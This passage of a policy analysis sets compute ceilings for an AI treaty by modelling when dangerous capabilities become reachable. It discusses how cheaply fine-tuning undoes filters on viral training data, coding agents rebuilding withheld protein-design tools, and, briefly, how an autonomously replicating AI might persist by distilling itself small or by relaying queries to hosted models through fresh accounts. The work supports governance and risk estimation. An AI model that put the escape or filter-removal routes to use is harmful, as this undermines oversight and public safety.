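In the level case, all four capabilities are equally likely to be reachable, so correlation can have its largest effect. A staggered case is more realistic. Suppose the median onset computes are half an order of magnitude apart, starting at 10^25 FLOP, and each distribution is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is then 1 standard deviation below the lowest median and 2.5 below the highest.

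| Capability | Median onset compute (FLOP) | Chance of being reachable at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift | 10^25 | 15.9% |
| Cyber offence | 10^25.5 | 6.7% |
| Autonomous replication | 10^26 | 2.3% |
| Automated AI research | 10^26.5 | 0.6% |

*All figures are invented, including the order of the capabilities.*

The chance that at least one threshold is crossed has a lower limit of 15.9% and an upper limit, calculated before rounding, of 25.4%. If the crossings are independent, the chance is 23.7%. The next table compares the two cases.

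| Dependence between the thresholds | Level case (5% each) | Staggered case at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit under any dependence | 20% | 25.4% |
| Independent | 18.5% | 23.7% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 14.4% | 20.2% |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 10.6% | 17.4% |
| Perfect correlation (also the lower limit) | 5% | 15.9% |

*All figures are invented or follow from invented figures.*

Going from independence to perfect correlation divides the combined chance by 3.7 in the level case but only by 1.5 in the staggered case. The gap between the upper and lower limits is the sum of all the chances except the largest. In the level case that is 15 percentage points, three times the chance of any single capability. In the staggered case the other three capabilities add up to only 9.6 points, while biological uplift contributes 15.9 whatever the correlation. If one capability is clearly ahead, an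 analyst's time is better spent on that capability's own distribution than on the correlation.

As the compute ceiling falls, the largest single chance makes up more of the maximum chance that at least one threshold is crossed. In the staggered case at 10^23 FLOP, the limits are 2.3% and 3.1%, so the largest single chance is about three-quarters of the maximum.

But this depends on the four distributions being equally wide, which is doubtful because the evidence is much better for some capabilities than for others. Suppose the analyst is less sure about automated AI research and gives it a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, leaving its median at 10^26.5 FLOP. The chance that it is reachable at 10^24 FLOP rises from 0.6% to 10.6%. At 10^23 FLOP the chance is 4.0%, compared with 2.3% for biological uplift, even though the median for automated AI research is more than thirty times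 higher. Far enough below the medians, the least understood capability contributes most to the chance that at least one threshold is crossed, so a capability that everyone expects to come last can still be the main reason for a low compute ceiling.

### The far tail

At a cautious ceiling, each capability has only a small chance of being reachable, so the calculation has to work for small probabilities. If each capability has a 1% chance and the correlation stays at 0.5, the chance that at least one is reachable is 3.4%. The upper limit is 4% and independence gives 3.9%, so the correlation lowers the answer much less than it did when each capability had a 5% chance.

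The reason is that the link between normal variables weakens at the extremes. *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) discusses a standard measure of this, called lower tail dependence. If one variable is in the lowest *u* of its distribution (the lowest 1%, say), there is some chance that another is in the lowest *u* of its own. Lower tail dependence is the value this chance approaches as *u* shrinks to zero. For normal variables, that value is zero at any correlation below 1.

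For two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ, the chance that both are in their lowest fraction *u* shrinks roughly like *u* to the power 2 / (1 + ρ), apart from a slowly changing factor. With a correlation of 0.5 the power is 4/3, so each time *u* falls tenfold, the chance that the second variable is extreme given that the first one is falls by a little more than half. As *u* shrinks, the two crossings rarely occur together, so the chance of at least one is close to the sum of their individual chances.

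This picture of AI progress may be wrong. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on building a "pause button" for AI, warns that new architectures and training techniques would soon make any fixed compute threshold outdated. A large enough breakthrough could reduce the compute needed for all four capabilities to below a ceiling that had looked safe for each.

The table compares the normal model at a correlation of 0.5 with a model based on a shared breakthrough. In the second model, half of each capability's chance of being reachable at *c* comes from a single breakthrough that would make all four reachable. The other half comes from independent surprises that each affect only one capability. "Second capability" means the chance that a specific other capability is reachable, given that one is.

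| Chance for each capability | Normal: at least one | Normal: second capability | Breakthrough: at least one | Breakthrough: second capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.4% | 24% | 12.1% | 51% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 13% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.37% | 5% | 0.25% | 50% |

*All figures are invented or follow from invented figures.*

In the normal model, the chance of at least one crossing is 72% of the sum of the individual chances in the top row and 93% in the bottom row. In the breakthrough model, it stays a little over 60% of the sum, however small the individual chances get.

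Slepian's inequality doesn't apply to the breakthrough model, and using it there could be badly misleading because a single correlation is a poor guide to the tail. For the 1% row, suppose the thresholds are independent apart from a 0.5% chance of a breakthrough that lowers them all by six orders of magnitude, an unrealistically large jump chosen to simplify the arithmetic. If each threshold otherwise has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the correlation between any two is only about 0.15, because the breakthrough is so rare. The normal model gives a 3.4% chance of at least one crossing at a correlation of 0.5, so the inequality would imply a higher chance at 0.15, but the breakthrough model gives 2.5%.

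Other models fall between these two and keep some tail dependence. The best known uses Student's *t* distribution, which resembles the bell curve but makes extreme values more common. *Non-linear dependences in finance* (2013) explains why extreme values tend to occur together in such a model. Very large price movements come from occasional bursts of volatility that affect every asset, so one extreme movement suggests the others are large too. The equivalent for compute thresholds would be discovering that the whole approach to forecasting was unsound. If cyber offence appeared at a ten-thousandth of the expected compute, few people would still trust the usual margins of error for the other three capabilities.

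The choice between the normal and Student models matters more when the correlation is high. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* gives figures for a Student model with 20 degrees of freedom, which is already close to normal. Its tail dependence is less than 0.7% when the correlation is below 0.3 to 0.4, so the normal model is a decent substitute there, but more than 10% when the correlation is above 0.7 to 0.8. An analyst whose correlation estimate is at the upper end of the range for AI thresholds should therefore try both models.

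If the four separate chances are fixed, the normal model, which leaves out tail dependence, usually gives a higher chance of at least one crossing in the far tail than a model with a common breakthrough. That makes it the more cautious choice for estimating the first crossing. In finance, by contrast, leaving out tail dependence is dangerous because banks fail when many loans go bad together. The normal model still understates how bad a crossing would be, since with a breakthrough all four dangerous capabilities would probably arrive together.

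An analyst can hold each capability's chance fixed while adjusting for dependence only if those chances already account for breakthroughs. If she arrived at 1% for each capability without considering breakthroughs, she has to add that possibility. A 2% chance of a breakthrough that makes all four capabilities reachable raises each one's chance from 1% to about 3%, and the chance of at least one from 3.4% to 5.3%.

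### Which capability comes first

Negotiators will also want to know which capability is likely to set the limit, because that is where better tests would help most. The chance that capability *i* comes first is

P(i is first) = ∫ f_i(x) × P(all the others > x, given that i is at x) dx

where *x* runs over all values of log compute and f_i is the probability density of capability *i*. In words, for every possible value of this onset compute, take how likely that value is, multiply by the chance that the other three are all higher, and add up the results. If the four are independent, the second factor is just the product of the three separate chances of being higher.

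For two capabilities with the same standard deviation σ and medians *d* orders of magnitude apart, the normal model gives a short answer. The one with the lower median comes first with probability

Φ(d / (σ × √(2(1 − ρ))))

If σ is one order of magnitude for both thresholds and their medians are half an order apart, the threshold with the lower median has a 64% chance of being crossed first when the two are independent, 69% when their correlation is 0.5, and 79% when it is 0.8. The chance rises with correlation because an error shared by both estimates moves both thresholds by the same distance and can't change their order. Only errors specific to one threshold can change the order, and these get smaller as the correlation rises.

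The same thing happens with all four capabilities in the staggered case:

| Capability | Chance of being first if independent | Chance of being first with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift | 52% | 62% |
| Cyber offence | 28% | 26% |
| Autonomous replication | 14% | 9% |
| Automated AI research | 6% | 3% |

*All figures are invented or follow from invented figures.*

The capability with the lowest median threshold is clearly the most likely to appear first, but there is a 38% to 48% chance that another appears before it. An agreement that guarded only against that capability would often miss the first dangerous one.

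### A simulation recipe

The formulas get awkward once the distributions have different shapes or a breakthrough is involved. A simulation handles all of this with a few lines of code or a spreadsheet:

1. Choose a median and a standard deviation for each capability, in orders of magnitude, and a correlation ρ.
2. Draw one standard normal number for the shared surprise Y, and one for each capability's private surprise Z.
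3. For each capability, calculate X = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × Z, then multiply X by the standard deviation and add the median. The result is the simulated onset compute as a power of ten.
4. Write down the lowest of the four results and which capability it belongs to.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 100,000 times.
6. The share of runs in which the lowest result is at or below the ceiling is the chance of at least one crossing. The share in which a capability was lowest is its chance of being first.

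Suppose that in one run of the staggered case, with a correlation of 0.5, the shared draw is −0.8 and the private draws are 0.3, −1.1, 0.6 and −0.2. The onset computes are then 10^24.65 FLOP for biological uplift, 10^24.16 for cyber offence, 10^25.86 for autonomous replication and 10^25.79 for automated AI research. Cyber offence comes first, at about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just above a ceiling of 10^24, so this run counts as safe.

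The code is worth testing on a case with a known answer. With four identical distributions, a ceiling 1.645 standard deviations below the median and a correlation of 0.5, the code should return about 14.4%. The random error is roughly 0.1 percentage points with 100,000 runs and more than a full point with 1,000. Estimating a very small chance takes more runs, because few runs will contain a crossing.

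The analyst can sort the lowest result from each run to get the distribution of the first crossing, then read off any percentile (setting a ceiling from it comes later). To look at the first crossing only in the dangerous cases, she can take the runs that fell below the ceiling and count how often each capability was lowest. To include a breakthrough, she can add a rare event that subtracts the same amount from all four results. Nobody knows the right correlation, so she should run the simulation at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 and publish all three answers.

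### Common mistakes

The lowest of the four medians is usually higher than the median compute at which the first threshold is crossed, so it is a poor substitute for it. In the staggered case, the lowest median is 10^25 FLOP, for biological uplift. Biological uplift alone has a 50% chance of being reachable there, and the other three capabilities can only raise the chance of at least one crossing. That chance is 73% if the thresholds are independent and 60% if their correlation is 0.5. The median of the first crossing is about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP with independence and roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP with a correlation of 0.5. It equals the lowest median only in special cases, such as perfect correlation with equally wide distributions.

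Averaging the four distributions is worse. At 10^24 FLOP, the average of the four chances in the staggered case is 6.4%, which is the chance that a capability picked at random is reachable. The average can never exceed the largest of the four chances, which is the Boole–Fréchet lower limit. Averaging is a reasonable way to combine several experts' views about the *same* capability, which is probably where the habit comes from.

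Analysts also often assume independence without saying so. Whenever someone multiplies the chances that each threshold is *not* crossed and subtracts the result from one, they have made that assumption. Anterola and colleagues use the formula in their model of cyberattacks, for an attacker who can get into a network either by phishing (tricking staff into giving access) or by exploiting a software flaw:

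chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance by exploit)

With invented chances of 30% and 40%, assuming independence gives 58%, but the answer could be anywhere from 40% to 70% depending on how the two events are related. A company that trains its staff badly may also be slow to update its software, in which case the two routes would tend to succeed against the same victims. Anterola and colleagues state that their model treats some probabilities as independent and neglects correlation between the stages of an attack, so readers can see what to adjust. If the normal model holds for onset computes and no correlation is negative, independence is a cautious assumption because it gives the highest possible chance that at least one threshold is crossed.

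Notation is a smaller source of error. Some versions of the one-factor model, such as the one in *Saddlepoint methods in portfolio theory* (2012), use β for the correlation between each variable and the shared factor. Others use ρ for the correlation between two variables, which equals β². If someone wants a correlation of 0.5 between two thresholds but enters 0.5 for β, the formula uses a correlation of 0.25. In the normal model, this mistake overstates the chance of a crossing, while entering a β in a formula written with ρ understates it.

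## Specialised models trained with less compute than the ceiling

The calculation so far gives each capability one onset compute, but a developer may have two ways of reaching it. On the general route, the developer trains a general-purpose model on broad data until it is good enough at the dangerous task along with everything else. On the specialised route, the developer trains or adapts a model for one domain, such as protein sequences or software vulnerabilities. The capability is reachable as soon as either route works, so

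onset compute = the lower of the general route's compute and the specialised route's compute

An analyst who looks only at general-purpose models may overestimate the training compute at which the first dangerous capability appears, because a specialised model may reach it with less. This mistake always makes a compute ceiling look safer than it is.

### What one extra route adds

The general routes to the four capabilities tend to succeed or fail together because they all depend on how efficiently the best training recipe turns compute into general capability. A model trained only on proteins depends much less on that recipe, and mostly on whether the existing biological data contain the pattern someone wants to learn. Its chance of success is therefore nearly independent of the others, and almost all of it adds to the total probability.

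In the level case, where each capability has a 5% chance of being reachable below the ceiling, a correlation of 0.8 gave a 10.6% chance of at least one crossing. Suppose we add one independent specialised route with a 10% chance of working below the ceiling. The chance of no crossing is then 0.894 × 0.9, or about 80.5%, so the chance of at least one rises to 19.5%. If some other safeguard cut the specialised route's chance to 1%, the total would fall to 11.5%.

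| Dependence between the general routes | No specialised route | Specialised route at 1% | Specialised route at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18.5% | 19.4% | 26.7% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 14.4% | 15.3% | 23.0% |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 10.6% | 11.5% | 19.5% |
| Perfect correlation | 5% | 6.0% | 14.5% |

*All figures are invented or follow from invented figures.*

The specialised route adds more to the risk when the general routes are more closely correlated. An analyst who argues that the risk is lower because the correlation is high therefore has more reason to look for specialised routes.

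Complete independence is an approximation, because many biological models use the same transformer design as language models and a better training method could help both. Without any assumption about dependence, the total at a correlation of 0.8 could be anywhere from 10.6% to 20.6%. Assuming independence puts it near the top of that range.

A specialised route also limits how much a lower ceiling reduces the risk. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and a lower ceiling cuts each general chance from 5% to 1%. Without a specialised route, the chance of at least one crossing falls from 14.4% to 3.4%. With a specialised route that has a 10% chance and needs too little compute for the lower ceiling to affect it, the total falls only from 23.0% to 13.1%.

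### How much compute biological models use

Biological sequence models learn from the letters of proteins or DNA much as language models learn from text. A typical protein model learns to fill in hidden letters in a sequence. In doing so, it learns which combinations survive evolution, and researchers can then use it to predict the effects of a mutation or, with some models, to propose new proteins.

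The largest early example is xTrimoPGLM-100B, which Tsinghua University and the company BioMap trained in the first half of 2023. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates that its training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. This is below the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, but six times the level at which a US government rule, since repealed, required reports on models trained mainly on biological data.

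The largest biological models have not grown much since. Epoch AI's 2026 *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, most released after September 2024. Training compute is known for only a few of them and ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The largest biological runs use about a hundred times less compute than frontier runs. Evo 2, one of the biggest, is a 40-billion-parameter model that the Arc Institute trained on genomes. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model of that size reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 4 trillion tokens. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would restrict only the largest biological runs.

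Growth has also slowed. Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading protein language models has risen about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, and compute for narrower protein models about 2.2-fold a year since 2022. Both rates are uncertain because each is based on fewer than 20 models.

More compute still helps in some ways. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* shows that the structural knowledge in its protein model ESMC improves predictably with training compute. ESMC was trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, and Biohub openly released it in May 2026 along with a tool that predicts protein structures.

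But Epoch AI thinks that the supply and quality of data hold biological models back more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. For example, *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* estimates that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost roughly $12 billion.

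### What these models can contribute to harm

Biosecurity researchers often say that language models "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge that experts already have, while biological models "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design something new. The estimate's illustrative definition of biological uplift concerns the floor, since it is based on whether science graduates complete more of the laboratory steps towards a known weapon when they have a model. A protein model outputs sequences and scores and can't explain to a graduate why an experiment failed, so it wouldn't reach that threshold on its own, however much compute was used to train it.

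A specialised model might have a different dangerous capability. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, worry about models that can predict or generate more transmissible variants of pathogens that cause pandemics. An analyst should list this as a fifth event with its own definition, because widening the definition of uplift to include it would make both less clear. The extra 10% enters the total in the same way whether it leads to an existing event or a new one.

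Researchers dispute how close current models are to such an event, but there are good reasons to think they are still far from it. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that cells and whole organisms are so complex and noisy that a genome alone may reveal little about how a virus spreads or how ill it makes people. They add that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, which would weaken this argument if the approach works widely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, reports in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* that large biological models still do badly on cases unlike their training data, particularly the effects of viral mutations. Even a perfect design would need someone with laboratory skills to make it work.

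A model's size is a poor guide to its danger. NTI finds that purpose-built tools still beat large biological models on specific tasks, and some of the most advanced models have little to do with pathogens. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome 2, for example, predicts how DNA variants affect gene activity in different human and mouse cells (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*).

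Testing a biological model alone can also miss the abilities it adds to a general model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a general AI agent combined with a biological tool may have abilities that neither shows in separate tests. The agent can provide explanations and handle the software, and the tool can supply predictions that the agent could not make. The combination therefore needs its own test, even if the agent and the tool each pass separately.

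### Leaving viral data out of training

Some developers try to keep specialised models from gaining dangerous capabilities by leaving dangerous data out of pre-training. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from Evo 2's training data. ESM3's developers left many viral proteins out of the training data for the openly released version of their protein model. Both models did worse on viral tasks as a result.

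In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including several AISI researchers, tested how well such a filter works and how long it lasts. They trained their own versions of ESM-2, the protein model that other developers adapt most often, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on data with viral proteins removed.

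One test compared the predicted effects of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 with all the training data, but by only 0.071 with viral proteins removed from it. On other proteins, the gain was about 0.23 either way. The filter therefore selectively reduced performance on viral proteins, and the reduction was greater for larger models. Most of the reduction, though, came from a single family of viruses.

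The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing data, which restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. The 3-billion-parameter model needed the most compute, at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or less than $80 of computing. By the rule of six, pre-training that model took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, so undoing the filter took roughly 0.4% as much compute as the original run. In its summary, AISI calls the filter "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

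If the same share applied to a biological model trained with 10^24 FLOP, undoing its filter would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP and cost around $13,000. MIRI's draft treaty requires no declaration for a run that small. But the share rose with model size in the experiment, so these estimates may be too low, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They tested only one family of models, and they measured skill at prediction tasks, which nobody yet knows how to convert into a level of danger.

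Filtering a language model's training data can make it far more resistant to tampering than other safeguards do, but overcoming that resistance can still take very little compute compared with a training ceiling. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text on dangerous biology resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. For the model tested, which had 6.9 billion parameters, that is only about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could do it for less than $100.

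The skill required is falling as well. Righetti and colleagues describe an experiment in which one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to fine-tune Evo 2 on the sort of data its developers had withheld. This took a weekend and cost about $760. The model got better at predicting the sequences it had trained on, but its improvement on new sequences was not statistically significant. They judge the risk to be low because other public models already do better on some of the relevant tasks.

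The filtering experiment does support restricting access to data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the models got worse mainly on those families, so they had not inferred the missing knowledge from related viruses. Someone who can't get the data may therefore be unable to restore the ability. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five levels of restriction for pathogen data. Most biological data would stay open, and the strictest controls would cover new data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. Data that are already public would be hard to recall.

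An analyst can include this by splitting the specialised route's chance in two:

chance of the route working = chance of getting the necessary data × chance that a run below the ceiling is enough, given the data

Using invented figures, if there is a 20% chance of getting the data and a 50% chance that a run below the ceiling is then enough, the route has a 10% chance of succeeding. Controls that cut the chance of getting the data to 2% would reduce the route's chance to 1% and the total in the level case from 19.5% to 11.5%. To get the same result by lowering the ceiling, negotiators would have to reduce the 50% to 5%, which could mean banning most biological models if a small run is enough.

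### Small models and software flaws

The best-known argument that small models are enough for cyber offence comes from AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and fixes software flaws. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it showcased several old flaws that the model had found in widely used software. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the relevant pieces of code to much cheaper models.

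For the main example, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, he gave eight models the function that contained the flaw and some background on how the system uses that function. All eight found the flaw at the first attempt, without tools. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Results varied much more on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reconstructed the whole problem and Moonshot's Kimi K2 most of it, but another model classified the code as sound.

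A critic, Chase Brower, then gave one of the models the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the test with six models, running each three times on both versions. All six found the flaw in the original every time. On the corrected code, only gpt-oss-120b was right in all three runs, and the models falsely reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs.

This weakens the first result a lot, because a model that calls everything dangerous would also have found the flaw eight times out of eight. In a program with one flawed function and 10,000 sound ones, a search with the retest's false-alarm rate would produce nearly 6,700 false reports along with the real one. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, since the corrected function used in the retest looks almost the same as the faulty one, but even a rate of 5% would produce 500 false reports.

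A larger objection is that handing a model the right function removes most of the search, and that recognising a flaw takes much less than using it in an attack requires. Fort acknowledges that he tested neither the search of a whole codebase nor the creation of a working exploit. He replies that a good system can make up for what the model can't do by narrowing the search, checking each report and filtering out the mistakes, and that models that are cheap to run can be used to search everywhere. AISLE's system has found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed.

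The reply is convincing for defence but less so for a training ceiling. AISLE used a range of models in that work, including Anthropic's, so its record doesn't show that small models would have been enough. Fort concedes a gap on exploits. Mythos Preview got around a tight limit on the size of its attack in a way that none of the smaller models proposed. Several proposed alternatives, but nobody tested them. Fort expects tools to narrow the gap, but the tests by Fasano and colleagues suggest that some of it remained, at least for GLM-5.2.

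A model that takes little compute to run may still have taken a lot to train. The compute needed to run a model depends mainly on how many parameters it uses for each token. The most reliable model in the AISLE retest, gpt-oss-120b, uses 5.1 billion, about a seventh as many as DeepSeek-R1. But its training took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is slightly more than DeepSeek-R1's and about five times a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a developer could do below that ceiling.

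Most of these models were general-purpose models working on a narrow question. The closest to a specialist was Codestral, which the French company Mistral built for programming. It found the FreeBSD flaw but raised false alarms in two of three runs on the corrected code, and it did worse than most of the others on the OpenBSD flaw. One model is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the general skills that hacking requires, such as reading documentation, understanding unfamiliar systems and changing plans when something fails. An existing general model adapted for hacking seems a more likely route to a dangerous capability than a cyber model trained from scratch on code alone with far less compute.

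### Borrowing from a larger model

A developer who adapts an existing model benefits from the compute someone else used to train it. This is common in biology, where Epoch AI found that about one model in five was a fine-tuned version of another. How to count that compute depends on whether the aim is to write a rule or estimate a risk.

It makes sense for a rule to count all the compute used to train a model, including earlier runs. A version of gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned with another 10^20 FLOP would then count as about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If an agreement counted only the new run, developers could build ever stronger models in small steps. But the total is misleading as a risk estimate when the weights are already public, because an attacker then needs only enough compute for the fine-tuning. The most compute-intensive recovery in the ESM-2 experiment took 12 to 20 hours on a single advanced chip,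 so inspectors watching for large clusters would have no chance of noticing it.

Distillation leaves more of the compute uncounted. Suppose a teacher model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token writes a trillion tokens of training material. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on this material takes another 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The total is 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, well below a ceiling of 10^24. If the teacher were GLM-5, whose pre-training took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, including that run would raise the total to nearly seven times the ceiling.

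A workable rule would count the compute used to train the student and to produce its training material. Counting the teacher's training too would be hard to enforce, because text from AI models is all over the internet and nobody can say which teachers a new model has learned from. Leaving it out matters less once a ceiling is in force, because nobody could then train much stronger teachers. The main danger comes from models that already exist when the agreement starts.

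A hacking model fine-tuned or distilled from a general model gets its planning and coding skills from that model, so if general models turn out to be better than expected, it will too. Unlike training a protein model from scratch, then, neither route adds a nearly independent chance of dangerous capability. In the one-factor model, an analyst should let these routes share most of the surprise Y, or simply lower the general route's onset compute to allow for them.

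### Coding agents that rebuild biological tools

A general model can also help someone build a specialised one. Some developers keep the code and weights of biological tools private, partly to prevent misuse, but publish papers describing how they work. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI and SecureBio, tested whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from the papers. It used three tools with legitimate research uses: one that designs drug-like molecules, ProteinMPNN, which designs a protein sequence to fit a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures.

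Each agent received the training data and either the paper or only its abstract, and had 12 hours on one modest graphics chip without internet access. The researchers compared the result with the original tool on one chosen function.

| Agent (with the full paper) | Molecule design | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101% | 110% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91% | 100%, by copying known structures |
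| Kimi K3 | 99% | 92% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100% | 77% | 18% |

*Average score over three attempts, as a percentage of the original tool's score.*

The agents could concentrate on the one function that was scored, so the scores above 100% don't mean that they improved on the original tools. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found no clear success on RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol returned proteins from a database instead of building a generator, and the best structures from Claude Opus 5 lacked a basic feature found in almost all of the original tool's structures. The time limit may partly explain these results, because the tool's own published code also scored 0% after 12 hours on the same chip.

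An attempt cost $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool. That is cheap, but the agents were given ready-made training data, which can be the hardest part to obtain, and they may have memorised published code. An automated check found signs of memorisation in 17 of the 24 attempts on ProteinMPNN, but in only 3 of 24 on the molecule tool, whose code is private.

These training runs use far less compute than the ceiling. An A100, which is faster than the chip in the test, would perform at most 1.3 × 10^19 operations in 12 hours, about a seventy-thousandth of a ceiling of 10^24. The agent isn't being trained when it writes the code, and its own training is already finished.

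Coding agents therefore hardly change the onset compute of a tool that experts could already build, because the minimum compute needed stays the same. They do increase the number of people who could build it, which raises the attempts per year and the chance of success in the expected-harm formula of Anterola and colleagues. If agents begin to design better tools than experts can, they will lower the onset compute too, and the specialised route will then depend partly on how capable general models are.

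| Route | New training compute | Compute from earlier models | Treatment in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised model trained from scratch | The whole run, up to about 10^24 FLOP for the largest biological models | None | A nearly independent chance |
| Fine-tuning a public model | Often tiny; at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP in the ESM-2 experiment | The original training run | Count only the new compute; link to the model it starts from |
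| Distillation | The student's training and the production of its material | The teacher's training | Count the new compute; link closely to the general route |
| Rebuilding a tool with a coding agent | The tool's own run, at most about 10^19 FLOP in the AISI test | The agent's training | More people able to attempt it; little change in onset compute so far |

### Replication and AI research

Computer worms have copied themselves between machines for decades, and they need no training compute. But a worm follows fixed instructions, and defenders can study it and block it. The definition of autonomous replication used here requires copies to survive for 30 days, which means adapting to whatever defenders do. A narrow model would struggle with that, because adapting takes a broad range of skills.

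Small size does help a system that has to copy itself between machines. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes, whereas GLM-5 takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs far more expensive machines to run. The most plausible specialised route is therefore a small model distilled from a large one and trained for the purpose. Alternatively, a program could avoid copying weights by copying only itself and sending its queries to a model hosted by a company. The company could stop it by closing the account, unless the program kept finding new ones. Both routes depend on general models, and both would become easier if the system could hack, so their probabilities should rise and fall with that of cyber offence.

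A specialised model is unlikely to meet the definition of automated AI research, which requires AI to double a developer's pace. If a narrow system instantly did one kind of task that had taken 30% of the total time, the work would go only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. To double the pace by itself, the system would have to take over tasks that fill at least half of the developer's time, so it would no longer be narrow.

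The closest attempt so far depends heavily on general models. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) further trained a model with 27 billion parameters to replicate scientific papers. Their system, Faraday, delegates work to general coding agents. It is specialised in directing research, but without those agents it would lose much of its ability to carry out the work.

An analyst might reasonably give each capability a small chance of appearing in a specialised model, say 2% for replication and 1% for AI research (invented figures). If these routes were independent of the others, they would raise the earlier total from 19.5% to 21.9%. The true increase should be smaller, because both routes depend heavily on the general models whose chances are already in the calculation.

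## Choosing one ceiling or several

The calculations so far start with a ceiling and give the chance that at least one dangerous capability is reachable below it. Negotiators have to work in reverse, first agreeing on the chance they will tolerate and then looking for the highest ceiling that keeps the risk within that limit.

### From a tolerated chance to a ceiling

Suppose the parties tolerate a 5% chance. If they had only one capability to worry about, the ceiling would be the 5th percentile of its onset compute, which is 1.64 standard deviations below the median on the logarithmic scale. In the level case, four capabilities have the same distribution and have to share the 5%. If they are independent, the chance *p* for each one must satisfy

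1 − (1 − p)^4 = 5%

which makes *p* about 1.27%. That point is 2.23 standard deviations below the median, so the ceiling has to be 0.59 standard deviations lower than it would be for a single capability. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, that leaves about a quarter of the compute.

| Dependence between the four capabilities | Chance allowed for each | Standard deviations below the median | Ceiling (FLOP) if the median is 10^26 |
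|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect correlation | 5% | 1.64 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 2.2% | 2.02 | 9.5 × 10^23 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1.5% | 2.16 | 6.9 × 10^23 |
| Independent | 1.27% | 2.23 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| Any dependence | 1.25% | 2.24 | 5.7 × 10^23 |

*All figures are invented or follow from invented figures. The standard deviation is one order of magnitude.*

The last row is 5% divided by four. By the upper Boole–Fréchet limit, this keeps the combined risk at or below 5% whatever the dependence between capabilities. The ceiling is only about 2% lower than the one for independent capabilities. Parties who can't agree on a correlation could use this ceiling, though they would give up some compute if the true correlation is high.

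In the staggered case, where the medians run from 10^25 to 10^26.5 FLOP, the correlation matters even less. The ceiling is about 10^23.36 FLOP with perfect correlation and 10^23.21 FLOP with independence, a factor of 1.4 apart. Other changes to this case move the ceiling more.

| Change to the staggered case | Ceiling for a 5% chance (FLOP) | Shift (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent capabilities) | 10^23.21 | 0 |
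| Perfect correlation | 10^23.36 | +0.15 |
| Median for automated AI research half an order lower | 10^23.19 | −0.02 |
| Median for biological uplift half an order lower | 10^22.8 | −0.4 |
| Standard deviation for automated AI research doubled | 10^22.8 | −0.4 |

*All figures are invented or follow from invented figures.*

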